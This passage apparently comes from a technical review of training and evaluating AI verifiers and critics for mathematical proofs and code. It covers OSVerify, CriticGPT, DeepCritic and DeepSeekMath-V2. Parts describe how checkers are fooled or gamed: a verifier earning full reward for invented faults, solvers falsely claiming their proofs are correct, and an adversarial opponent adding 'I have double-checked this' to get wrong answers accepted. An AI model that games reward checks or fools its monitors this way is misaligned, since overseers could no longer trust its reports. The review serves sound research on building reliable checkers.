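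The same strict prompt helped much less on problems with a numerical answer. The model accepted 16% of solutions with the right answer and about 8% of those with the wrong one, compared with 75% and 54% under the general prompt. It became far stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of solution apart. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, in which case the model was correct to reject them.

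### Requiring five passes

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a revision loop built around a search for errors. Huang and Yang prompted the verifier to find and report every issue without fixing any. It sorted the issues into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in justification. The solver then revised its proof, and the loop accepted a proof only after it had passed the verifier five times.

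The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an independent evaluation, the models scored between 21% and 38% when each chose the best of its own 32 solutions. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution, because the pipeline also revised the proofs, and Huang and Yang ran it repeatedly in search of a correct solution.

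Huang and Yang believe that their verifier seldom missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. They acknowledge that this is an impression and that they have no measurements of the verifier's effectiveness. The verifier also reported gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps, so an optional step reviewed each reported issue and deleted the mistaken ones before the solver saw the list.

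### Pessimistic voting

Accepting a proof only if every check passes is *pessimistic voting*, in which one rejection is enough. If a verifier rejects an item with probability q on each check and the checks are independent, n checks reject it with probability:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The checker in the earlier 1,000-answer example rejects 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The table shows what repeating the check would do if the checker's verdicts on each answer were independent.

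| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 5% | 76% |
| Majority of five checks | 16% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Any of five checks rejects | 83% | 23% | 91% |
| Any of 16 checks rejects | 99.7% | 56% | 99.7% |

Majority voting makes this checker worse because most of its verdicts on wrong answers are acceptances. Pessimistic voting lets an occasional rejection decide the result, which catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a finding that answers were usually wrong when verifiers disagreed about them, which supports pessimistic voting. But the review also describes a verifier that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, and pessimistic voting would make it reject even more right answers.

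The table is too optimistic, because a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that half of the wrong answers contain an error that the verifier never notices, and that it rejects each of the others 60% of the time. One check still rejects 30% of wrong answers, but five checks reject only 49%, and no number of checks can reject more than 50%. Each added check also rejects more right answers, so after five checks only 78% of the accepted answers are right.

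The shared errors described earlier limit checks by different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no voting rule can recover the right verdict on those.

### Looking at smaller parts

The *progressive* version of the method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. These three levels take at most seven checks, and an obvious error takes only one.

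On 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, this lowered GPT-5 mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% and raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. By a rough calculation, d′ rose only from 1.8 to 1.9, while c fell from 0.5 to 0.1. As with the code-review prompts, most of the measured change was in strictness.

However, some of the rejections counted as false were correct. The researchers reviewed proofs that human graders had marked correct but the verifier had rejected, and sorted the verifier's objections.

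| Verifier | Critical error that graders missed | Minor error | Invented error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The measured rates therefore understate how well the stronger verifiers performed. For Qwen3-30B, a rule that lets one objection decide the outcome mostly gives more weight to invented errors. Each of these samples has at most 20 cases, and the method's designers also classified the objections.

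The extra checks use many more tokens. On the six 2025 olympiad problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points without a verifier, using the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens. In a revision loop with 12 parallel checks of the whole proof, it scored 17 and used 1.31 million. With progressive checking, it scored 22 and used 985,000.

Splitting a proof into steps doesn't always help. Mahdavi and colleagues found no improvement when a model judged each step independently and then combined the verdicts. A step taken out of context can look unjustified even when an earlier part of the proof supports it.

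### Separating proposed errors from confirmed ones

A checker that searches harder finds more real errors and invents more false ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, address this by giving the search and the decision to separate model calls. Their procedure, OSVerify, works as follows:

1. **Split.** A model divides the solution into two consecutive parts, and then divides each part again unless it is too small to split. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven pieces.
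2. **Propose.** For each piece, a *proposer* reads the problem, the full solution and the piece. It lists specific errors, quoting the faulty text and explaining how each one affects the result. The list may be empty.
3. **Validate.** A *validator* reads the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
4. **Decide.** Each proposed error's score is the share of "substantial" votes it receives. The solution's score is the highest of these, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

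The proposer's prompt tells it to flag important steps that lack justification, even in borderline cases. The validator is a separate call, and its prompt says that wrongly failing a solution is worse than missing an error. One confirmed error is enough to reject a solution.

The validator has to decide whether a solution contains a substantial error. While rechecking a test set, the researchers found such an error in a solution that human annotators had originally marked correct. In the problem, a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution relied on the claim that every internal cut must run all the way across. This is false, because if a square has one rectangle filling its top half and two smaller squares side by side below, the vertical cut stops halfway up. The error is substantial because the rest of the solution depended on that claim.

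Nie and colleagues argue that confirming a proposed error is easier than finding one. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions to research-level problems, it scored a random invalid solution as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors, it scored a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks used different items and GPT-6 Astra, rather than a person, decided which proposed errors were substantial.

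### The objective and the benchmark results

OSVerify is for problems where valid solutions are rare and experts review whatever the verifier accepts. Its objective is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the false rejection rate under a cap. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then:

reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p)f / [p(1 − r)]

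Suppose that 1% of solutions are valid and the verifier rejects 5% of those. If it accepts 62% of invalid solutions, experts review about 65 solutions for each valid one they find, compared with about 32 if it accepts 30%.

The researchers used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate the case where problems are too hard for a verifier to check reliably. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 comes from a university mathematics competition, Hard2Verify from several recent contests and FirstProof-Eval from research problems. In threshold voting, the model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of those verdicts are rejections. A zero means the method exceeded the 5% limit, so the researchers counted it as accepting every solution.

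| Model | Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | One verdict | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| | Pessimistic voting, 16 checks | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| | Threshold voting, 16 checks | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| | OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| | OSVerify, trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | One verdict | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| | Pessimistic voting, 16 checks | 0% | 83% | 0% |
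| | Threshold voting, 16 checks | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| | OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify left 46% fewer invalid solutions for people to review than threshold voting did, averaged over the three test sets. Training the validator raised the reduction to 57%. With GPT-5 mini, the average reduction was about 35%, and it was only 16% on Hard2Verify, where voting already worked well.

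Raising the number of whole-solution verdicts from 16 to 64 did not close the gap. The rejection rate of gpt-oss-120b fell from 41% to 40% on Putnam100 and stayed at 36% on FirstProof-Eval.

The caps are less certain than the table suggests. The test sets contain 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions, so a 5% cap allows only one or two false rejections. Each threshold was also chosen on the same solutions used to test it. In a better test, the thresholds were set on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Threshold voting could not reject anything under the 5% target, because the model's votes had been unanimous in rejecting at least two of the 100 valid solutions.

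### Training the validator

OSVerify can also confirm an imaginary error every time. With a cap of zero, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version did not reject any invalid Putnam solutions, which implies that at least one valid solution received a unanimous "substantial" verdict. After training, it rejected 86% of them under the same cap.

The training used 1,687 proposed errors. The researchers labeled errors from valid solutions as not substantial. They labeled errors from invalid solutions as substantial only if the untrained validator, given a reference answer, confirmed them in at least three of five attempts, and they discarded the rest. The validator then judged the errors without the reference answer and received a reward when its verdict matched the label.

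Training the validator cannot help with an error that the proposer never lists. When the proposer found a real error in an invalid solution on Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already nearly always confirmed errors in that solution. Training left the result about the same, at 83% compared with 85%.

### Cost and use on research papers

On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them for validation. It was still more efficient than voting. On Putnam100, with each method at its best settings and using about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41% of invalid solutions, compared with 86% for OSVerify and 95% for the trained validator. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the settings using the test set.

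OSVerify used stronger models to check research papers. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, identifies the model used as GPT-6 Astra.

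Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also describes a draft proof of a conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one, which suggests that the procedure itself helped.

These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that matter to specialists. They don't show how often it raises false alarms, because neither source gives a count of OSVerify's mistaken reports on the papers. They also don't include a comparison with an ordinary request to find errors that used the same model and amount of computation.

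### When to use an external test instead

A verifier's opinion is unnecessary when a program can settle the question, as it can for Stechly and colleagues' puzzles. If an agent claims to have added 200 records to a database, a query can count them.

Jin and Chen used test runs to correct code-reviewing models that rejected too many correct programs. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or failed, and kept it if only the fix passed. Averaged over five models, false rejections fell from 55% to 16% on one set of programs and from 69% to 29% on another.

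The benchmark's tests are close to an answer key, so most projects should expect weaker results. Many correct programs that would pass those tests were still rejected, perhaps because some of GPT-4o's extra tests checked for things the task did not require. Weak tests let buggy programs through instead. On a set of 40 programs with shallow tests, the filter accepted one more buggy program for most of the models.

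A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. In 2025, Huang and colleagues considered that this took too much computation for general use, citing a system that needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for one competition problem. This checking has since become more practical for those with enough computing power. Liu reports that OpenAI released Lean proofs for all ten of its results on open problems in August 2026.

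Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem. Liu describes a dispute over whether the two matched in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Experts' time is better spent examining the statement than rereading lines that Lean has already checked.

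Many tasks have no complete test, but a reviewer's individual objections can often be tested. Jin and Chen suggest that a code reviewer should have to cite the requirement the code violates and give a specific input on which it fails. Running the code on that input then shows whether the objection is valid, without relying on another model's opinion.

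## Training critics to find errors

Most of the procedures covered so far change a critic's instructions, whereas training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes many critiques, a rule or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Whether the trained critic tends to endorse or object therefore depends heavily on which earned more reward.

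### Rewards for the verdict

Suppose that 80% of the answers in a training set are right, and that the critic earns 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each mistaken one. A critic that accepts everything earns 0.8 on average. A *class-balanced* reward gives the right answers, taken together, the same weight as the wrong ones:

balanced reward = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

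Accepting everything and rejecting everything now each earn only 0.5. The table also includes a critic with the same ability to detect errors as the checker in the 1,000-answer example (d′ of 1.1), at two levels of strictness.

| Critic | Plain accuracy | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rejects everything | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| d′ = 1.1, lenient (c = 1.3) | 0.82 | 0.60 |
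| d′ = 1.1, neutral (c = 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the reward is plain accuracy, this critic scores highest at the lenient setting, even though it accepts 76% of wrong answers there. Its ability to detect errors raises its reward by only 0.02 over accepting every answer, so training does little to develop that ability. With the balanced reward, the critic scores highest at the neutral setting, and the same ability adds 0.21.

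Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers has the same effect as balancing the reward. But the critic then behaves as if half of all answers were wrong, which is too strict for a good solver. If the solver is right 95% of the time, about 89% of the answers the neutral critic rejects are right. A developer may therefore need to reset the critic's threshold for rejecting answers after training.

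Rewarding objections produces the opposite failure. If a critic gets a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and nothing for accepting a right one, it does best by rejecting everything, which means inventing a fault in every right answer. The balanced reward avoids that, but it still depends only on the verdict, so a critic that rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary flaw gets the same reward as one that finds the real flaw.

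### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried to reward the content of critiques by having people rank them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on faults in code written by ChatGPT.

Ranking critiques is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so the researchers first had contractors insert bugs:

1. A contractor edited a piece of ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor was supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
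2. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description.
3. The researchers trained a *reward model* to predict these rankings.
4. They trained the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Known bugs made it easier to tell which critiques had found an error. Contractors agreed with each other less when they ranked critiques of unaltered code. Critics trained only on such rankings did much worse, although GPT-4, rather than people, measured that difference.

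The trained critic made relatively few comments. They were more often correct, but it could miss problems that ordinary ChatGPT mentioned. The researchers compensated with a search at the time of use. The search forced the critic to quote passages of the code and comment on them, sampled 28 critiques, and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

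Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. At 0.3 per comment, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Critiques chosen with a higher bonus catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. The developer can change the bonus without retraining. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for producing training data.

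Contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item, but they wrote fewer comments and were sometimes unfamiliar with the software libraries involved. But the model critics invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fewer such comments than CriticGPT alone.

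The two main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so the study reports no false rejection rate for correct code. The closest substitute is a comparison with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search caught more real problems than that model and a larger share of its claims were true, which indicates that it detects bugs better and doesn't just object more readily.

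McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor working without critiques did so in 6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The contractors who saw a critique may also have deferred to it.

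### Rewarding the revision

Human rankings are expensive. On problems with an answer key, a developer can instead let the solver revise its answer after reading the critique and reward the critic if the revision is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three rewards of this kind with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, as both solver and critic on school mathematics problems. Only the critic's training continued during the experiment. Write r(y) for the correctness of the first answer, 1 or 0, and r(y′) for that of the revision:

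- refinement reward = r(y′)
- improvement reward = r(y′) − r(y)
- correction reward = 1 if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 if the revision was wrong

The refinement and improvement rewards made the critic too conservative, so the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but also corrected few wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the solver corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong. Each reward made the critic's verdicts more accurate on either right or wrong answers and less accurate on the other kind, as a change in strictness would.

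A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that an objection leads the solver to fix a wrong answer 20% of the time and to spoil a right one 40% of the time, and that an endorsement leaves the answer unchanged. Let w be the critic's estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. Under the refinement reward, objecting raises the expected reward only if 0.2w is greater than 0.4(1 − w), so the critic should object only when w is above 67%. The improvement reward gives the same threshold, because it differs only by subtracting r(y), which the critic cannot affect. The correction reward counts a spoiled answer as a loss of only 0.2, so the threshold falls to 29%. In each case the threshold depends on how well the solver revises, which has nothing to do with whether the first answer was right.

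Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In stage one, the critic earned 1 if its verdict on the first answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In stage two, it earned:

r(y′) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is correct) − β₂ × (distance from the stage-one critic)

The last term penalizes the critic for drifting from the model that stage one produced, and β₁ and β₂ set the weights. For Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH set of competition problems, verdict accuracy rose from 67% to 79% in stage one and to 83% in stage two. Without the verdict reward and the penalty in stage two, final verdict accuracy was 78%. Removing those terms had a much smaller effect on the solver's accuracy after revision, which was 48.6% with them and 47.3% without them.

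The next table gives verdict accuracy for the larger critic, Qwen2.5-7B. The "fine-tuned" critic had only learned to imitate sample critiques. The constant-verdict column shows what a critic would score by always giving the more common verdict. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Solver and test | Solver's accuracy | Constant verdict | Fine-tuned critic | Two-stage critic |
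|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 46% | 54% | 68% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76% | 76% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AQuA | 63% | 63% | 69% | 78% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 85% | 85% | 83% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TheoremQA | 22% | 78% | 24% | 51% |

On the first four tests, the two-stage critic clearly did better than giving the same verdict every time. On TheoremQA, which was not part of its training, it was more than twice as accurate as the fine-tuned critic but far less accurate than rejecting every answer would have been. The fine-tuned critic must have accepted nearly every answer there. If the two-stage critic rejected few right answers, it still accepted about 60% of the wrong ones.

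Revision raised the solver's accuracy on TheoremQA by 8.8 points with the two-stage critic and by 8.1 points with the fine-tuned one. The solver wrote a second answer whatever the critic's verdict, so most of that gain probably came from trying again rather than from the critic catching errors.

These test results don't separate verdicts on right answers from verdicts on wrong ones. The paper's training curves do, and they show that stage one improved both, so the critic did not simply become stricter. But stage one rewards plain accuracy. The smaller solver was right on 37% to 66% of problems across the three main tests, which gives a critic little incentive to accept every answer. If the solver were usually right, the same reward would favour acceptance unless the developer balanced the data.

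### Combining the two rewards

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) balanced the data in *RefCritic* by keeping at most one right and one wrong answer per problem. They trained critics from two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the second of which reasons at length before it answers.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 critiques in which a larger model had reached the correct verdict. This raised the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy from 52% to 81% on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. But the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many of the critiques reached the right verdict by faulty or shallow reasoning, and their advice was often vague.

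The 81% may also be lower than a critic would score by rejecting every answer. The solver got only 14% of these problems right, so if the tested answers were typical, such a critic would have been correct 86% of the time.

The reinforcement learning that followed used this reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct) + λ × (share of revisions that are right)

The second term applies only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer. The solver then writes eight revisions using the critique. Generating revisions is slow, so the researchers set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps and to 1 for the next 300.

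With λ at 1, the reward slightly favors objecting. Accepting a right answer earns 1, while rejecting a wrong one earns between 1 and 2. If revisions succeed about half the time, the critic should reject any answer that is more than 40% likely to be wrong. Unlike the correction reward in Xi and colleagues' experiments, this one gives the critic nothing for objecting to a right answer, so the critic still has a strong incentive to get the verdict right.

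After training, one round of critique and revision raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 14.4% to 21.2% for the Qwen solver and from 49.1% to 56.3% for the R1 solver. To measure the effect of the revision reward, Tang and colleagues trained a second Qwen critic for the same number of steps without it (λ = 0 throughout), and the Qwen solver's accuracy reached 19.6%. The revision reward added 1.6 points on the AIME and between 1.3 and 2.1 points on the two other mathematics tests. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts on balanced data.

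The critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 critic. The critics evidently learned, in part, to put more effort into each check.

### Deliberate critiques of each step

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepCritic* that critiques by existing models mostly repeated the solver's reasoning and then approved it. In one example, a solution claimed that if four consecutive even numbers add up to a perfect square y², then y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct restated the claim and called it correct. The claim is true, but the model had not worked through it. The researchers then trained their own critic, also called DeepCritic, which worked through the algebra but wrongly rejected the claim on the grounds that y only has to be even. That is not enough, because if y were 4, the four numbers would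 be the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7.

To teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check more carefully, the researchers had the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 4,500 long critiques of solutions whose steps people had already labelled:

1. The larger model criticized one step at a time.
2. It then criticized its own critique, either by checking the step in another way or by looking for a flaw in the first critique.
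3. The researchers kept a solution only if the second round judged every step correctly.
4. The larger model merged both rounds into one critique.

In the critiques kept for training, the first round misjudged 14% of the wrong steps and 3% of the right ones, and the second round corrected those verdicts. The training examples therefore included cases of a critic reversing its verdict, usually for a good reason.

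Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these critiques, then applied reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 for identifying the first wrong step, or for confirming that there was none, and 0 otherwise. One version of this training used about 40,700 solutions with human labels, and another used 14,200 with automatic labels. To produce the automatic labels, the researchers cut each solution off after each step and had a model complete it several times. They labeled a step as the first error if no completion after it reached the right answer and most completions from the earlier steps did.

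### Results on ProcessBench

Both DeepCritic and RefCritic report results on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The problems range from school exercises (GSM8K) through competition mathematics (MATH) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-Math). Each solution carries a label giving its first wrong step or stating that every step is right. The critic has to give the same label. Its score is:

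F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic finds the first error, and b is the share of right solutions that it accepts. A critic that accepts everything scores zero, because a is zero. If b is 90% and a is 30%, the score is 45%.

| Critic | Average F1 before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, human labels) | 33% | 66% |
| RefCritic (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) | 50% | 68% |
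| RefCritic (R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) | 69% | 77% |

GPT-4o scored about 60%. RefCritic was trained without step labels, so Tang and colleagues had another model extract from each critique the number of the step identified as wrong. They report only the F1 score. A score of 68% could come from finding 68% of errors and accepting 68% of right solutions, or from finding 52% and accepting 98%, so the result does not show whether RefCritic accepts fewer wrong solutions when it rejects the same share of right ones.

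Yang and colleagues report both parts. The table shows the Qwen critic before and after training, alongside R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size with no special training as a critic.

| Problems | Errors found: before | After | R1-Distill | Right solutions rejected: before | After | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 61% | 57% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| MATH | 23% | 64% | 58% | 14% | 16% | 12% |
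| OlympiadBench | 15% | 52% | 44% | 14% | 27% | 20% |
| Omni-Math | 15% | 48% | 34% | 19% | 29% | 25% |

On GSM8K, the critic found twice as many errors and rejected fewer correct solutions. On MATH, it found nearly three times as many errors, while its false rejection rate barely changed. These results are the clearest evidence in the five studies that training improved detection without making the critic stricter. On the two olympiad sets, false rejections rose considerably, so part of the gain there came from the critic objecting more often.

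ProcessBench counts a rejection as a miss if the critic points to the wrong step, so the untrained critic may have rejected many more wrong solutions than the table suggests. If so, training partly taught it to locate errors in solutions it was already rejecting.

DeepCritic compares less favourably with the reasoning model. It had the higher F1 on all four sets, but a rough calculation that treats each located error as a hit puts its sensitivity (d′) higher only on Omni-Math, about the same on MATH and OlympiadBench, and lower on GSM8K. On those other three sets, its F1 was higher because it was stricter, which brought its two kinds of accuracy closer together and so raised their harmonic mean. General training in reasoning had evidently given a model of the same size much the same ability to find errors.

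On Omni-Math, DeepCritic and another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both rejected about 29% of correct solutions, but DeepCritic found 48% of the errors, compared with 41% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The trained critic, DeepCritic, also helped solvers revise their answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 74.0% to 77.2% after revision with DeepCritic's feedback, but fell to 72.2% with the untrained critic's. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the critic, accuracy rose to 80.0%, but often because the critic continued past the first error and solved the problem itself. A critic can therefore score well on a revision test by supplying the answer.

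### Checking the reported faults

ProcessBench can test whether a critic points to the right step because people have labelled the steps. Most proofs have no such labels. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to address this with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model for writing and checking proofs that it released in November 2025.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had mathematical experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with this reward:

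score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This left a loophole. Suppose a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n covers only even values of n. The verifier might give it 0 for misusing the definition of an even number, even though the proof uses that definition correctly. Because 0 is the right score, the verifier earns the full reward despite inventing the fault.

The researchers closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a second checker that reads the verifier's report and judges whether the faults in it are real and justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's reports on the same three-point scale, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became:

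reward = score reward × quality of the report

(A further factor makes the reward zero if the report does not follow the required format.) Because the terms are multiplied, the report with the invented fault now earns 0. A report that gives the proof a score of 0 because the proof omits odd values of n earns 1.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier seems to have improved the verifier's stated reasons without reducing its wrong verdicts. The quality ratings also come from the meta-verifier. A verifier trained to raise those ratings could do so by learning to describe imaginary faults more convincingly, so experts need to confirm the improvement.

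The meta-verifier also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof many times, and when it reported a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier voted on whether the report was sound. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no report of a fault was upheld, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but gave no figures.

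This procedure fails when the verifier never notices an error. However many times it examines such a proof, it reports no fault, the proof gets a 1, and the next round of training rewards the verifier for accepting it. The meta-verifier cannot help because it reviews only the faults that the verifier reports. OSVerify's trained validator, described earlier, has the same limitation. *ScalePRM* (2025), which trains models that score each step of a solution, includes a prompt for a similar second check that asks both whether the verifier's objections were valid and whether the verifier missed errors in the steps it passed.

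With a lot of computing time, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts marked the proofs. The fully correct proofs had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. This suggests that few wrong proofs would pass all 64 checks, but the paper does not report how many did, and its three contests had only 24 problems in total.

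### Rewarding a solver for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They trained the model to assess its own work more honestly with the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The accuracy term compares the model's score for its own proof with the verifier's score, and multiplies the result by the quality of the faults it lists. For well-formed replies, the possible outcomes include:

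| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Says it is right, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| Right | Says it is fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Says it is fundamentally flawed and names the real fault | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Says it is right | 0 |

A solver that cannot fix its proof earns more reward by admitting the fault than by claiming success. This could reduce deference by giving a checking model fewer false claims of correctness to defer to. But the verifier decides which proofs count as correct, so a solver that confidently presents a wrong proof still earns the full reward, including the part for accurate self-assessment, if the proof is convincing enough for the verifier to accept.

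It is still unclear whether trained critics resist such errors, because the main results of the five training studies do not separate confidently stated wrong answers from other wrong answers. CriticGPT's training came closest to using deliberately difficult errors, but the contractors made their bugs hard to spot rather than arguing persuasively for them. Other researchers have trained models to produce persuasive errors. A critic that improves at mathematics may reject more wrong answers but still accept one that comes with a claim that it has been checked. Researchers could test this by giving a critic the same wrong answers before and after training, each with and without such a claim, and comparing how much the claim changes its verdicts.

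## Training critics against opponents that produce convincing errors

The critics described so far trained on errors that solvers made by accident or that contractors inserted. These errors don't adapt to the critic, so a weakness they fail to expose can persist throughout training. In *adversarial training*, a second model learns to write wrong answers that the critic accepts, and the critic then trains on those answers. If adding "I have double-checked this" gets wrong answers accepted, the second model should learn to add it and keep doing so until it stops working.

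### A two-player game

Call the second model the *opponent*. It works on problems with known solutions, so a program can label each answer right or wrong without relying on the checker. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the following rewards to single steps of a solution, but they work equally well for whole answers:

- The opponent gets 1 for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, 0 for a wrong answer that it rejects, and −1 for a right answer.
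- The checker gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a mistaken one.

Half of the checker's training items are right and half are wrong. Write f for its false acceptance rate on the opponent's answers and r for its false rejection rate. If all of the opponent's answers are wrong, the average rewards are:

opponent's reward = f

checker's reward = 1 − f − r

The checker's reward is the class-balanced reward described earlier, rescaled so that accepting everything or rejecting everything averages zero.

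Suppose the checker reviews 100 right answers, half of which claim that the solver double-checked them, and 100 wrong answers from the opponent. It accepts 20% of the wrong answers that don't make this claim and 70% of those that do. It rejects 10% of the right answers whether or not they make the claim.

At first the opponent adds the claim to 50 of its 100 answers. The checker accepts 10 of the 50 plain answers and 35 of the 50 with the claim, so f is 45%. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the opponent then adds the claim to 90 of its 100 answers. The checker now accepts 2 of the 10 plain answers and 63 of the 90 with the claim, which raises f to 65%.

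The checker then trains on these answers. The table shows what it would earn from different ways of responding.

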